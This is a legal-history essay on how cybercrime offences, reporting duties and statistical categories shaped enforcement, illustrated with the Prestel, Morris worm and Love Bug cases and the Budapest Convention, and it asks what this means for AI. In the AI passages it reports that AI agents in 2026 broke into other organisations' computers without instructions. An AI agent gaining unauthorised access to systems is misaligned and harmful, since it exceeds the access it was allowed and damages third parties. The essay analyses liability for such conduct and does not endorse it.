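# How legal categories of harm shaped the enforcement of cybercrime law, and what that means for AI

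## What a legal category of harm does

Cybercrime law, the branch of criminal law that deals with computers as both targets and tools, is fairly young. The U.S. Congress passed the first federal hacking statute in 1984 and widened it in 1986 into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Britain followed with the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. The first international treaty on the subject, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, dates from 2001, and the UN General Assembly adopted a worldwide one in December 2024. All four centre on unauthorised access, which means entering a computer system without permission.

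Each of these texts sorts harm into categories. A legal category of harm is a class of conduct or event that a law names and attaches consequences to, such as a criminal charge, a duty to report or a code in the police statistics. These categories may matter a great deal, because officials tend to have forms, powers and budgets for the harms that the law names and may have none for the rest. Since 2023 lawmakers have been writing such categories for artificial intelligence. The first hard cases came in 2026, when AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step) broke into other organisations' computers. It is hard to judge how much the wording of the AI categories will matter without knowing how much the wording of the older ones did.

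### Three kinds of category

In an invented case, a bookkeeper in Leeds logs into the booking system of a clinic in Ohio with a former colleague's password. She reads some patient records, tries to copy the whole file and crashes the server. The clinic loses two days of appointments.

The most familiar kind of category is the offence, which determines what a prosecutor can charge. The bookkeeper has probably committed several offences. Offences can overlap, so one evening's conduct can support charges of both access and damage.

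A reportable event is one that an organisation must tell an authority about. The duty here falls on the clinic, which is the victim. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), an expert panel's report on how the United States should count cybercrime, describes two such duties. Under a 2022 law, the federal cybersecurity agency was drawing up a rule that would give businesses in 16 critical sectors 72 hours to report a major incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Companies listed on the stock market have four business days to report an incident after judging it material. The agency is meant to keep its reports confidential, while the stock-market rule exists to inform investors. Neither duty depends on there being a criminal, so the event could still be reportable if a technician had crashed the clinic's server by mistake.

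Statistical classes determine what officials count. Unlike offences, they must together cover everything, and each event must fall into exactly one class, or the totals will be wrong. The National Academies panel also wanted a small number of broad classes, because a police officer filling in a form may not know the technical details. It based its classes on the penal codes, reasoning that crime is unlawful behaviour and not merely bad behaviour.

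A single event can fall under some of the three kinds of category and not others. If the clinic reports the intrusion to the cybersecurity agency but never to the police, there is an offence and a report but no entry in the crime figures. If nobody notices the intrusion, there is only an offence.

### The parts of an offence

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states drew on for their own codes, divides an offence into conduct, the circumstances around it, its result and a required state of mind. For computer crime, it helps to split the circumstances further into the victim and the territory. A prosecutor has to establish every part. For example, under the Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, the government must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer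 without authorisation, that the defendant recklessly caused damage as a result, and that the computer was of a kind the law covers, each beyond reasonable doubt.

A legal category of harm first defines what conduct counts. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the bookkeeper commits an offence if she causes a computer to perform any function, intending to access programs or data and knowing that she has no authority to do so. She need not succeed, so a mistyped password is enough. Reading the password off a sticky note and walking away is not, because she hasn't used a computer. Under the broadest access offence in the CFAA, she must also obtain information, so the failed login would count only as an attempt, which the statute also punishes.

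Now change only what is in her head. Suppose the colleague had told her that the clinic wanted her to keep using the account, and she believed it. Every keystroke is the same, and the section 1 offence is gone, because she did not know that the access was unauthorised. This required state of mind is the mental element, lawyers' *mens rea*. The *Model Penal Code* grades it in four steps:

- purpose, where the person's conscious object is to do the thing or bring about the result;
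- knowledge, where the person is aware of what they are doing, or practically certain of what will follow;
- recklessness, where the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk;
- negligence, where the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not.

The bookkeeper's liability for the crash depends on her state of mind and on which country's law applies. Section 3 of the British Act covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer or with recklessness about impairing it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, compared with two for simple access. If she saw a warning that the copy might overload the server and continued, she was reckless. If the risk never occurred to her, she was at most negligent and section 3 does not apply. The American CFAA has one offence for intentional access that recklessly causes damage and another for intentional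 access that causes damage and loss, whatever the intruder thought about the risk. The second carries a maximum of one year in prison for a first offence, and it would cover the bookkeeper even if she were merely careless.

Results matter less than a layperson might expect. Section 3 does not require the server to go down, since an act done with the required intent or recklessness is enough. Under the CFAA, results mostly set the penalty. A first offence of reckless damage carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if it causes one of a list of harms, which include losses of at least $5,000 within a year and any impairment of a patient's medical care. The clinic's cancelled appointments could well qualify. If she had instead crashed a hairdresser's booking system and cost the owner $4,000, the maximum would probably be one year.

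American law identifies the victim of a computer crime through the machine that was attacked. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, "protected computers" include those used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers almost anything on the internet. The federal offence would not cover an isolated machine that had no connection to such commerce and that neither a bank nor the federal government used. The access offence protects the system and its data, and hardly accounts for the people whose data the system holds, such as patients. The National Academies panel doubted whether it is fair to count the data holder as the only victim when a breach can affect thousands or millions of people.

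The last part is territory. British courts need what the Computer Misuse Act calls a significant link with the country. The bookkeeper's presence in Leeds is one, and a target computer in Leeds would be another. If she were in Lisbon and the clinic were still in Ohio, the link would exist only if she were a UK national and her act were also a crime in Portugal. If she were French, British law would not apply to her, though American law still would.

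### Dual criminality

Having an offence that fits is of little use to Ohio if the bookkeeper is in another country. Countries usually help one another with arrests and evidence only if the act is a crime in both, a rule called dual criminality. In *Collins v. Loisel* (1922), the US Supreme Court considered the extradition of a man wanted in India for obtaining a pearl button by false pretences. It held that the particular act had to be criminal in both places, but the two crimes could differ in name and scope. The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, adopted in 2024 and published by the Council of the European Union in 2025, contains the same principle. Where countries require dual criminality, the underlying conduct must be a crime in both, even if they call the offence by different names.

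If there is no matching offence, the case can stop. In *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused extradition on a price-fixing charge covering 1989 to 2000 because price-fixing was not an offence under English law in that period unless it involved something worse, such as deception.

Because the test is based on conduct, a difference in a single part of an offence can defeat a request. The UN convention lets a state make access a crime only when it is done with dishonest intent. If the bookkeeper were in a state that had taken this option, and had logged in only out of curiosity, her login would be a crime in Ohio but not at home. Her own government could then refuse to extradite her. It could also decline to collect evidence, although the treaty would allow it to help.

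### Cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crime

A gap in the law matters more for some crimes than for others, and the most common way of dividing up cybercrime helps explain why. Cyber-dependent crimes, such as spreading malware, could not exist without computers. Cyber-enabled crimes are older crimes, such as fraud, that computers make easier. In *Conceptualizing Cybercrime*, Phillips, Davidson and colleagues (2022) trace this division to the legal scholar Susan Brenner in 2007 and call it the most widely used in the field. Also in 2007, the criminologist David Wall proposed three categories: crimes against the machine, such as hacking; crimes using the machine, such as scams; and crimes in the machine, where the content itself is the harm, as with online hate or abusive images. The bookkeeper would commit a crime using the machine if she billed insurers with the stolen records, and a crime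 in the machine if she posted patients' photographs online.

Prosecutors can usually charge a cyber-enabled crime under an older offence, as when they charge email fraud as fraud. A cyber-dependent crime often has no older equivalent, so until a legislature creates the category, a prosecutor has to stretch a law about theft or trespass that fits poorly. Some of the material covered by content crimes was already illegal in print, and some was not illegal anywhere. The borders between categories are also less firm than the definitions suggest. The National Academies panel put ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, among the acts against machines. Under the two earlier classifications it reviewed, one of them the United Nations', the same attack is extortion, with a flag to record that a computer was involved.

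Phillips and colleagues also report a proposal for a further type of cybercrime, covering crimes carried out by artificial intelligence, robots or self-learning technology. This category is defined by the technology and leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign for autonomous misbehaviour, meaning a harmful or forbidden act by an AI system that no person told it to commit. The access offences require a person who intended the access or knew that it was unauthorised, and the *Model Penal Code* even defines an act as a bodily movement. When software picks the target by itself, the conduct and the damage may be the same as when a person breaks into a computer, yet the people behind the system may have had no guilty state of mind, and a court cannot convict the system.

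### The claim and its rival

The claim to test is that the wording of the law determines much of how cybercrime is enforced and studied. Prosecutors would bring the cases that fit the offences, agencies and their funders would attend to the harms that appear in the statistics, and researchers would study what they can count and what they can examine without breaking the law. Several writers on cybercrime assume something like this. Phillips and colleagues hold that even small variations in how people conceive of cybercrime could affect how it is measured and how authorities respond. *Dual criminality in the digital age*, an article by a Rwandan judge, argues that differing legal definitions frequently delay or obstruct cross-border investigations. Both describe a plausible mechanism, but neither shows how large the effect is.

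The rival explanation is that categories mostly record priorities already set by other forces. *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (Stuntz, 2001) argues that definitions of crimes play a much smaller part in deciding who gets punished than lawyers suppose. In Stuntz's account, they chiefly empower prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers". Politics and the influence of victims also matter. A bank with a security department can push a case in ways that a harassed teenager cannot. Difficulty of proof matters too, and it can shape the categories themselves. *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, Kyron Huigens's reply to Stuntz, summarises the argument with the example of American fraud statutes, where tangible harm was dropped as an element because the need to prove it hindered prosecutions of political misconduct.

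Enforcement also depends on money and staff. According to a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), dual criminality and harmonised laws are essential, but investigations still run into slow exchange of evidence and shortages of funds, equipment and trained people. Stuntz, however, was writing about American criminal law, which is very broad. An eleventh offence changes little for a prosecutor who already has ten to choose from, but Stuntz's argument has much less force where there is no offence at all.

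A new law and a rise in cases can coincide whether the legal category steered enforcement or only recorded a change already under way, because politicians alarmed by a harm tend to legislate and find money in the same year. The order of events is better evidence. If arrests under older laws, police budgets and press attention were all climbing before the new category existed and kept climbing afterwards, the category was probably only a record. If little happened for years while the harm was common and well known, and cases began once the wording changed, with no new money, that suggests the category steered enforcement. Comparing countries that faced the same harm at the same time but legislated years apart is better still, because it holds the technology and much of the public mood constant.

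A new code in the police statistics raises the recorded total from zero even if detectives do nothing differently, so charges, convictions and spending are better evidence of a category's effect than recorded crime. If prosecutors were already charging the same conduct under an older offence, and won about as often, the new category added only a label and perhaps a longer sentence.

The clearest evidence that legal categories steer enforcement is a case that someone wanted to bring but lost because the law had no category for it. In *Norris*, American prosecutors had already charged Norris, but the price-fixing extradition failed because there was no matching English offence. The clearest evidence for the rival view is an offence that is rarely used for years until a new unit or budget arrives, even though the statute has not changed. Both could turn out to be common, because a missing offence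 can end a case by itself, but nobody has to bring a case just because an offence exists.

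## Hacking becomes a crime of unauthorised access, 1970s to 1991

Prosecutors in the United States and Britain were charging people for misusing computers under laws against theft, fraud, forgery and criminal damage well before most legislatures had made such misuse a crime. Those cases are good evidence of how the lack of a legal category affects enforcement, because the conduct already existed and only the offence was missing.

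### Hacking as theft

Hacking looks most like trespass or burglary, but Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, found no sign that anyone had prosecuted it under ordinary trespass or burglary laws. Those crimes generally require some part of a person's body to enter a property, and a hacker can gain access to a computer remotely.

Theft was a more promising charge, but it requires someone to take a thing and leave its owner without it. In *Ward v. Superior Court* (1972), the first major American prosecution to produce a published decision, a California court held that computer impulses were intangible and so fell outside the statute. In 1977, Virginia's highest court decided that unauthorised use of a computer could not be larceny. Later judges accepted computer time, data and passwords as property, but they still had to explain what the victim had lost. In *United States v. Seidlitz* (1978),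 a former employee of a military contractor logged in with a stolen password and downloaded valuable software. The appeals court upheld his conviction for wire fraud, although the contractor still had its copy. In *State v. McGraw* (1985), a city employee in Indianapolis ran a private sales business on the city's computer. The Indiana Supreme Court held that this was not theft, because the city had lost nothing.

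On Kerr's reading, judges looked for real harm and called it theft when they found it. The results were often reasonable, but nobody could have predicted them from the wording of the law, and an intruder who only looked around had probably committed no crime. Donald Ingraham, a state prosecutor, thought it absurd to make victims prove an injury beyond the intrusion itself. He compared it to repealing the burglary laws and charging a shop break-in as theft of floor space, with the shopkeeper having to calculate what the space was worth.

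Florida passed the first state computer crime law in 1978, and 45 states had one by late 1985. *Computer Crime* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1986), a report for the U.S. Congress, described a survey of 106 police officials and prosecutors in states with such laws. The survey identified only 67 investigations under them, which led to 56 indictments and 32 convictions. Many of the prosecutors didn't know their state had a computer crime law. Some preferred the theft and burglary laws because the penalties were heavier, and many used the new offence only when it clearly fitted better than an older one. This supports Stuntz's view that one more offence changes little for an American prosecutor who already has several. The new laws probably mattered most for plain intrusions, where the older ones were weakest.

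### The Prestel case

British prosecutors also improvised, charging computer misuse in the 1980s as criminal damage or fraud, according to the All Party Internet Group's *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), the report of an inquiry by members of Parliament. Some hackers were charged under the Theft Act 1968 with abstracting electricity, meaning dishonestly using it without authority, which poorly described what they had done.

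A case about Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over the telephone network, exposed the problem. Subscribers dialled in and typed a ten-digit customer number and a password. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold repeatedly logged in with other people's numbers and passwords. They obtained information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on subscribers' accounts. The House of Lords, in *Regina v Stephen William Gold and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), accepted that they mainly wanted to show off their skill and that it had never occurred to them that they might be committing forgery.

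Prosecutors nevertheless charged the two men with forgery. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a person commits forgery by making a false instrument, intending that somebody will accept it as genuine and act on it to someone's prejudice. An instrument could be a disc, a tape or another device on which information is "recorded or stored", and the Act treated fooling a machine as fooling a person. The indictment's nine sample counts gave little idea of what the false instrument was, and the trial judge had to ask during the closing submissions. The prosecution eventually said it was the user segment, a small area of the Prestel computer that briefly held the customer number and password while the computer checked them against its records, and then cleared them. On this argument, the hackers had turned part of British Telecom's own computer into a forgery by typing in somebody else's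 details. The judge left the question to the jury, which convicted both men in April 1986.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in July 1987. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, held that "recorded or stored" implied some degree of permanence, whereas the number and password were gone almost at once. There was also a logical problem, because the machine that the hackers had deceived seemed to be the same thing as the false instrument. In his view they had dishonestly gained access to a databank by a trick, which was not a criminal offence, and it was for Parliament to decide whether it should be. The House of Lords agreed unanimously in April 1988. Lord Brandon held that to record or store something is to keep it for an appreciable time in order to retrieve it later. He also endorsed Lord Lane's description of the case as a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act not designed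 for them. (Procrustes, in Greek myth, stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed.)

This is strong evidence that categories can decide cases, since what the two men had done was not seriously disputed and the prosecution failed because no offence fitted. However, prosecutors might have done better with a charge of criminal damage, because the men had altered data. In 1991 the Court of Appeal upheld a criminal damage conviction against Nicholas Whiteley, who had tampered with data on JANET, the network that linked British universities. English law could therefore already cover some of the damage that hackers did, and the clearest gap was the intrusion itself.

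### Why the new laws punished access

In November 1987 the MP Alex Carlile asked whether the government would amend the forgery Act to cover hacking, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered a new offence instead. The Scottish Law Commission's *Computer Crime* (1987) had appeared a month before the Court of Appeal's ruling in the Prestel case, so the case sped up reform but did not start it. The size of the problem did not drive reform either. In November 1988 a minister told the Commons that the Home Office did not collect information about the extent of hacking (Hansard, 1988).

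Emma Nicholson introduced the first bill in April 1989, but it ran out of time. The Law Commission published its recommendations that October, Michael Colvin took them up in a private member's bill, and the Computer Misuse Act became law on 29 June 1990, a little over two years after the Lords' decision. Section 1 made unauthorised access a crime in itself. Section 2 made it a more serious crime if the intruder intended to commit another offence, such as theft. Section 3 covered unauthorised modification of computer material, which in principle did not require access. According to Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (2019), supporters of section 1 regarded digital trespass as a new kind of wrong because it compromised a computer's integrity even if the trespasser did nothing else.

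Congress took longer to reach the same idea. In 1977 Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed a federal law against using computers to commit fraud or theft, using them without authority, and altering or destroying data. The bill stalled, largely because other members feared that it extended federal power too far. By 1984 there were at least ten bills. Several focused on fraud and damage, but the one that passed, from Congressman William Hughes, focused on trespass, and the House report compared the offence to "breaking and entering". The 1984 Act made it a felony to obtain classified information through unauthorised access. Obtaining financial records that way, or trespassing in a federal computer, was a misdemeanour. Negotiators with the Senate removed two wider clauses, which would have covered interstate commerce and applied to gains or losses of $5,000.

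Building the law on access had practical advantages. Copying data leaves the original in place, so a prosecutor may be unable to prove a loss. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), its report on the bill that widened the law, quoted a Department of Justice complaint about fitting "the square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft". The committee also described the 414 Gang, teenagers who broke into the computers of a New York cancer hospital in 1983. They reached the radiation records of 6,000 patients and could have changed the doses. No money was at stake, so a law based on financial loss would not have covered them. Defining the crime by the computer the intruder entered also limited federal law to federal concerns, which had been the point of disagreement since 1977.

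Defining the crime as unauthorised access left out much of the abuse by employees, who usually have permission to use the computer. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that security experts almost unanimously considered outside hackers a much smaller problem than insiders. Congress did punish employees who exceeded their access to obtain financial records or carry out a fraud. But in 1986 the Senate committee deliberately excluded federal employees who opened files they were not authorised to see within their own department, partly to protect whistleblowers, and it aimed the new damage offence at outsiders. This focus on outsiders reflected news coverage of teenage hackers more than the evidence about insiders.

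Another gap was harm done without getting into a computer. Flooding a website's connection with traffic can make the site unreachable without changing anything on it. In the United States, the 1986 damage offence required unauthorised access first. In Britain, prosecutors advised in 2002 that section 3 might not cover all such attacks, and two industry witnesses told the All Party Internet Group that some had gone uninvestigated because "no crime could be framed". Parliament reworded section 3 in 2006 to cover impairing a computer.

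Neither country required computer owners to take precautions, although the Office of Technology Assessment observed that simple ones would have stopped many of the incidents in the news. Both legislatures also said little about what made access unauthorised. American courts later extended the term to cover breaches of contract, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren* (2021).

### The Morris worm

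The first major test of the American damage offence involved a program that did more than its author wanted. In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a program to demonstrate how poor security was on the internet, which then linked mainly universities, government offices and military sites. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set out the facts in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The program was a worm, which copied itself from one computer to another. It could get in through a bug in a mail program, a bug in a program that gave out information about users, or a feature that let users of one computer into another without a password. It could also guess passwords.

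Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. He knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm first checked whether a computer already had a copy. Because other programmers could have blocked the worm by making their computers always answer yes, Morris made it copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. He expected any copies to vanish when the computer next shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

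Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, and computers around the country crashed or froze. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the message arrived too late because the network was clogged. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

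Prosecutors charged Morris under the 1986 damage offence, which covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000. Federal interest computers included government and bank computers, and computers in different states. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, and that he was not guilty because he had not meant to stop anybody using a computer.

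The legislative record gave some support to Morris's argument that the government had to prove he intended harm. The Senate committee had written that the offence was for people who intentionally damage data, and the House committee had called it "malicious damage". The government relied on a change in the text. The 1984 provision put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm, but in 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and put that word only before the access. The Second Circuit found this persuasive. It added that Congress had raised the standard to protect people who stumble into someone else's files, a concern about access rather than damage. The government therefore had to prove that Morris intended to get into the computers without authority, but not that he intended any harm.

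Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his permission, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully send mail to other machines. The court replied that he had used a hole in the mail program, not its mail function, to get into computers where he had no account. It upheld the conviction, which left in place his sentence of three years' probation, a $10,050 fine, 400 hours of community service and the cost of his own supervision.

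Morris conceded that his conduct was punishable as trespass in government computers, a misdemeanour, so the argument over the position of the adverb "intentionally" decided whether he was also guilty of a felony. In Britain, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, as first enacted, required an intent to impair a computer or its data, or to hinder access to them. Under that wording, Morris would most likely have faced only the section 1 access offence, which then carried at most six months in prison.

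### The damage offences today

Congress later rewrote the provision. The U.S. Code of 1997 already contained the three-part offence that is still in force, section 1030(a)(5).

| Part | What the person must do | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Must intend the damage |
| (B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | Must be reckless about the damage |
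| (C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | None required, but the access must cause both damage and loss |

The Act counts it as damage to corrupt data or software, and also to make data, software or a whole computer system less available to its users. Part (A) requires unauthorised damage but not unauthorised access, so it can apply to an employee who plants destructive code on a system they are allowed to use. This closes part of the gap in the law's coverage of insiders. Part (A) is also the most serious of the three parts, with a maximum sentence of ten years for a first offence that causes one of the serious harms on the statute's list, and more if someone is badly hurt.

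Part (C) leads to the same result as *Morris* without any dispute over whether "intentionally" applies to the damage as well as the access. Part (B) might also cover Morris's conduct, because he knew that extra copies could crash a machine and chose a design that allowed them. A jury would have to decide whether he consciously took that risk.

Part (C), which lawyers sometimes describe as liability without fault, requires no fault for the damage but does require intentional access, just as part (A) requires a knowing transmission. Someone whose program damages other people's computers commits none of the three offences if they neither knowingly sent anything nor intentionally gained access.

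### What *Morris* settles about runaway programs

Misjudging what a program will do is no defence to the damage offence if a person deliberately sent it to enter computers they had no right to enter. It is also no defence that the person never chose the individual machines, or that nobody was at the keyboard when the program got in. The Second Circuit treated the worm's entries as Morris's own. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), the Ninth Circuit also held that the government need not prove an intent to cause damage.

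Morris wrote the worm's methods of entry himself and released it on purpose, so the court did not have to consider a program that broke in when its author had not wanted it to. The worm was an experiment, and he lost control only of how fast it copied itself. If it had escaped from a test machine at Cornell through some fault, prosecutors would have struggled to show intentional access, and the knowing transmission that part (A) now requires would also have been missing. Carelessness in building or guarding the program would not have met either requirement. When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 without instructions to do so, *Morris* was therefore a less useful precedent than it might appear.

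The answer is less clear when the program's author expects the break-in. The Senate committee explained in 1986 that it preferred "intentionally" to "knowingly" because a person can know that a result is practically certain without wanting it. It took intention to mean that the result was the person's "conscious objective". On that view, someone who runs a program expecting it to break into a stranger's computer, but hoping that it won't, has not intentionally accessed that computer. A jury might well infer the intention anyway, and the court in *Morris* did not say how strong the expectation would have to be for that.

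The committee did write, however, that a person who enters another's files by mistake should withdraw immediately, and that deliberately staying is an intentional crime. By analogy, someone who learns that their program is inside other people's computers and leaves it running could be liable from that point on. Morris's case did not test this idea, because he entered deliberately from the start and tried, too late, to shut the worm down.

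## The Love Bug and the Budapest Convention, 2000 to 2004

More than eleven years after the Morris worm, a program released in the Philippines did far more damage, and no court convicted anyone for it. On 4 May 2000 people around the world began receiving an email headed "ILOVEYOU", usually from someone they knew, with an attachment that looked like a love letter. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony to a Senate subcommittee from the audit office of the U.S. Congress, reports that the attachment, once opened, tried to mail itself to everyone in the user's Outlook address books, replace picture, video and music files with copies of itself, and install another program that stole passwords. By six that evening a monitoring centre at Carnegie Mellon University had received reports involving more than 420,000 internet hosts.

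The Love Bug worm hit the British Parliament, Belgium's banking system and companies such as Ford. The U.S. health department received about three million of the messages and did not fully restore its email until 9 May. Nobody knows what the worm cost. Early estimates ran from $100 million to more than $10 billion, and GAO declined to endorse any of them because lost working time is hard to price and companies rarely disclose all their losses. The number of victims is also uncertain. Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* (2000) put it at 2.5 to 3 million of the 84 million people who received the message, while the legal scholar Susan Brenner, in *Approaches to cybercrime jurisdiction*, cites an estimate of more than 45 million.

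### No offence to charge in Manila

Internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in the flat of Onel de Guzman, a former student at a computer college in Manila. According to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*, his teachers had rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords, and they noticed that the worm resembled it. According to Brenner, Philippine and American agents then struggled to get a search warrant, because spreading a virus was not a crime in the Philippines. When the agents raided the flat on 8 May, they found diskettes and telephones but no computer or modem.

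Investigators looked for a law that might fit and settled on a 1998 act that carried up to 20 years in prison for fraud with "access devices" such as credit cards, account numbers and passwords. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules* reported that, within weeks of the outbreak, a senior justice official, Elmer Bautista, had advised against using it. He wrote that the act did not mention hacking and that a hacker's intention is "not to defraud but to destroy files", a doubtful description of a program that tried to steal passwords.

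The case against Reonel Ramones, a bank worker whom agents had arrested during the raid, collapsed first. In June, according to Pinsent Masons' *Case dropped against Love Bug suspect*, a senior prosecutor admitted that there was no law under which to charge him. Investigators still charged de Guzman on 29 June with theft and with breaking the 1998 act. In August the justice department dismissed both charges, ruling that the 1998 act did not apply to hacking and that the evidence of theft was inadequate.

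By then the Philippines had a hacking law. *Philippines / Cyber Law* (Cutler, 2000) reported that a bill on electronic commerce had been before the country's Congress for four years. President Joseph Estrada signed it in June, a few weeks after the outbreak, but it could not be applied retroactively to what de Guzman had done in May. As with the Prestel case in Britain, a failed prosecution seems to have sped up a reform already under way.

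The missing offence also protected de Guzman from prosecution abroad. The Philippines and the United States had an extradition treaty, in force since November 1996 (Senate of the Philippines, *Extradition Treaty*, 1994). But according to a document laid before the U.S. Congress, it covered only acts that both countries punished with more than a year in prison. An American request would therefore have failed on dual criminality, as the price-fixing request did in *Norris*. Brenner concludes that because the Philippines could not prosecute him, it could not extradite him either.

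About a month after the dismissal, investigators asked the justice department to revive the charges. They argued that prosecutors had overlooked the use of the virus to break into computers, according to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*. The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001) reported that investigators were still pursuing the suspect a year after the outbreak.

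The Love Bug case is strong evidence that a missing legal category can stop a prosecution. The harm was worldwide, the FBI was helping, and the investigators badly wanted to prosecute. The gap in the law even made it harder to get the warrant to gather evidence. But a hacking law might not have been enough for a conviction. De Guzman acknowledged that he might have released the worm by accident and refused to say whether he had written it. Prosecutors would have had to show that he sent it deliberately, and they had never found the computer.

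### Four years of drafting

The best-known attempt to close such gaps is the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, that then had more than 40 member states. Its 2022 edition of the *Convention on Cybercrime* contains the treaty, the explanatory report and the drafters' recollections. The explanatory report cites the recent spread of viruses around the world as proof that crime no longer stops at borders. But the drafters started work in April 1997 and published a version of the treaty in April 2000, a month before the Love Bug, so the worm illustrated the problem without setting the treaty's categories.

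Those categories go back to the 1980s. A 1986 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommended that states consider punishing a minimum list of computer abuses that included fraud, forgery and interception. Most of its committee, but not all, wanted to add unauthorised access. The Council of Europe put unauthorised access on its minimum list in 1989, but states could ignore that list because it was only a recommendation.

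Many countries did not have clear cybercrime laws in the 1990s. Martha Stansell-Gamm, who negotiated for the United States, recalls tracing intruders abroad and hearing foreign police question whether there had been a crime. Some decided that the case was close enough to fraud, forgery or criminal damage and helped. Others did not, and the trace ended there. In 1995 she asked investigators from one European capital whether their law would let them trace an intrusion through a local university. They conferred for some minutes, then told her they had no idea but would do it. So police sometimes helped even without a clear offence, but investigators could not count on it.

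In February 1997 the Council's governments set up a committee to write a binding treaty. Delegations came from 41 member states and from Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. The committee was due to finish by the end of 1999 but needed another year. Between April 1997 and December 2000 it held ten full meetings and fifteen meetings of a smaller drafting group. The treaty opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. It entered into force on 1 July 2004, after the required five ratifications, at least three from Council members.

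### The nine offences

The convention requires each party to criminalise nine kinds of conduct. Articles 2 to 6 protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and data, three aims the drafters took from computer security. Articles 7 and 8 deal with forgery and fraud, Article 9 with child abuse material, which the treaty calls child pornography, and Article 10 with copyright. Most of the articles let a state narrow the offence.

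| Article | Conduct that states must make a crime | How a state may narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Illegal access | Entering all or part of a computer system | Require a breach of security measures, a dishonest intent or a networked computer |
| 3. Illegal interception | Intercepting non-public transmissions by technical means | Require a dishonest intent or a networked computer |
| 4. Data interference | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Require serious harm |
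| 5. System interference | Seriously hindering a system by sending, altering or deleting data | Decide for itself what counts as serious |
| 6. Misuse of devices | Making, supplying or possessing hacking tools or passwords for use in the offences above | Leave out everything except supplying passwords and access codes |
| 7. Forgery | Producing false data for others to treat as genuine for legal purposes | Require an intent to defraud |
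| 8. Fraud | Causing a loss of property by manipulating data or a system for dishonest gain | No option |
| 9. Child abuse material | Producing, offering, distributing, obtaining or possessing it through a computer | Leave out obtaining, possession, and images that show no real child |
| 10. Copyright | Wilful infringement on a commercial scale by means of a computer | Use other effective remedies in limited circumstances |

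Parties must also punish people who help commit these offences and, for most of the offences, people who attempt them. The explanatory report describes the list as a minimum, so a state may punish more. Articles 7 to 10 cover older crimes that people increasingly commit with computers, and a state need not pass new laws if its existing ones apply to those crimes.

Nearly all the Convention's offences require the person to act "without right", which broadly means without permission or another legal justification. All of them require intention, and the drafters left its exact meaning to national law. The Love Bug would have fallen under Article 4 because it overwrote files, and under Article 5 because it overloaded mail systems. Neither article requires unauthorised access, so they also cover the flooding attacks whose illegality had been in doubt in Britain and which had fallen outside the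 American offence of 1986.

The intention requirement makes the treaty's minimum narrower than American law. According to the explanatory report, Article 5 applies only if a person intends to hinder the system seriously. Morris wanted his worm to go unnoticed, so his conduct would have been illegal access under Article 2 but probably not system interference. If de Guzman had really released the Love Bug by accident, he would have committed neither data nor system interference, however much damage it caused.

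### What the drafters argued over

Making unauthorized access a crime in itself was contentious. Opponents of a broad offence pointed out that some intrusions create no danger and that some reveal weaknesses the owner can then repair. As a compromise, the first sentence of Article 2 of the Budapest Convention defines the offence broadly, and the second lets each state add conditions, an option that the UN convention later repeated. This made the treaty easier to join, but it also made it less certain that an intrusion would be a crime in both states, as dual criminality requires.

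Article 6 caused a long debate because criminals and security professionals use many of the same programs. One proposal would have covered only tools designed exclusively for crime, but the drafters thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove this. Another would have covered every tool and relied on the user's intent alone. The drafters settled on tools designed or adapted "primarily" for committing an offence, and also required intent that someone use them to commit one. In the United States, academics and security firms feared that drafts of the article would make their work criminal. Betty Shave, another American negotiator, recalls that the drafters believed the intent requirement was protection enough but changed the text anyway to emphasise the article's narrow scope. The final article expressly excludes authorised testing and protection of a computer system.

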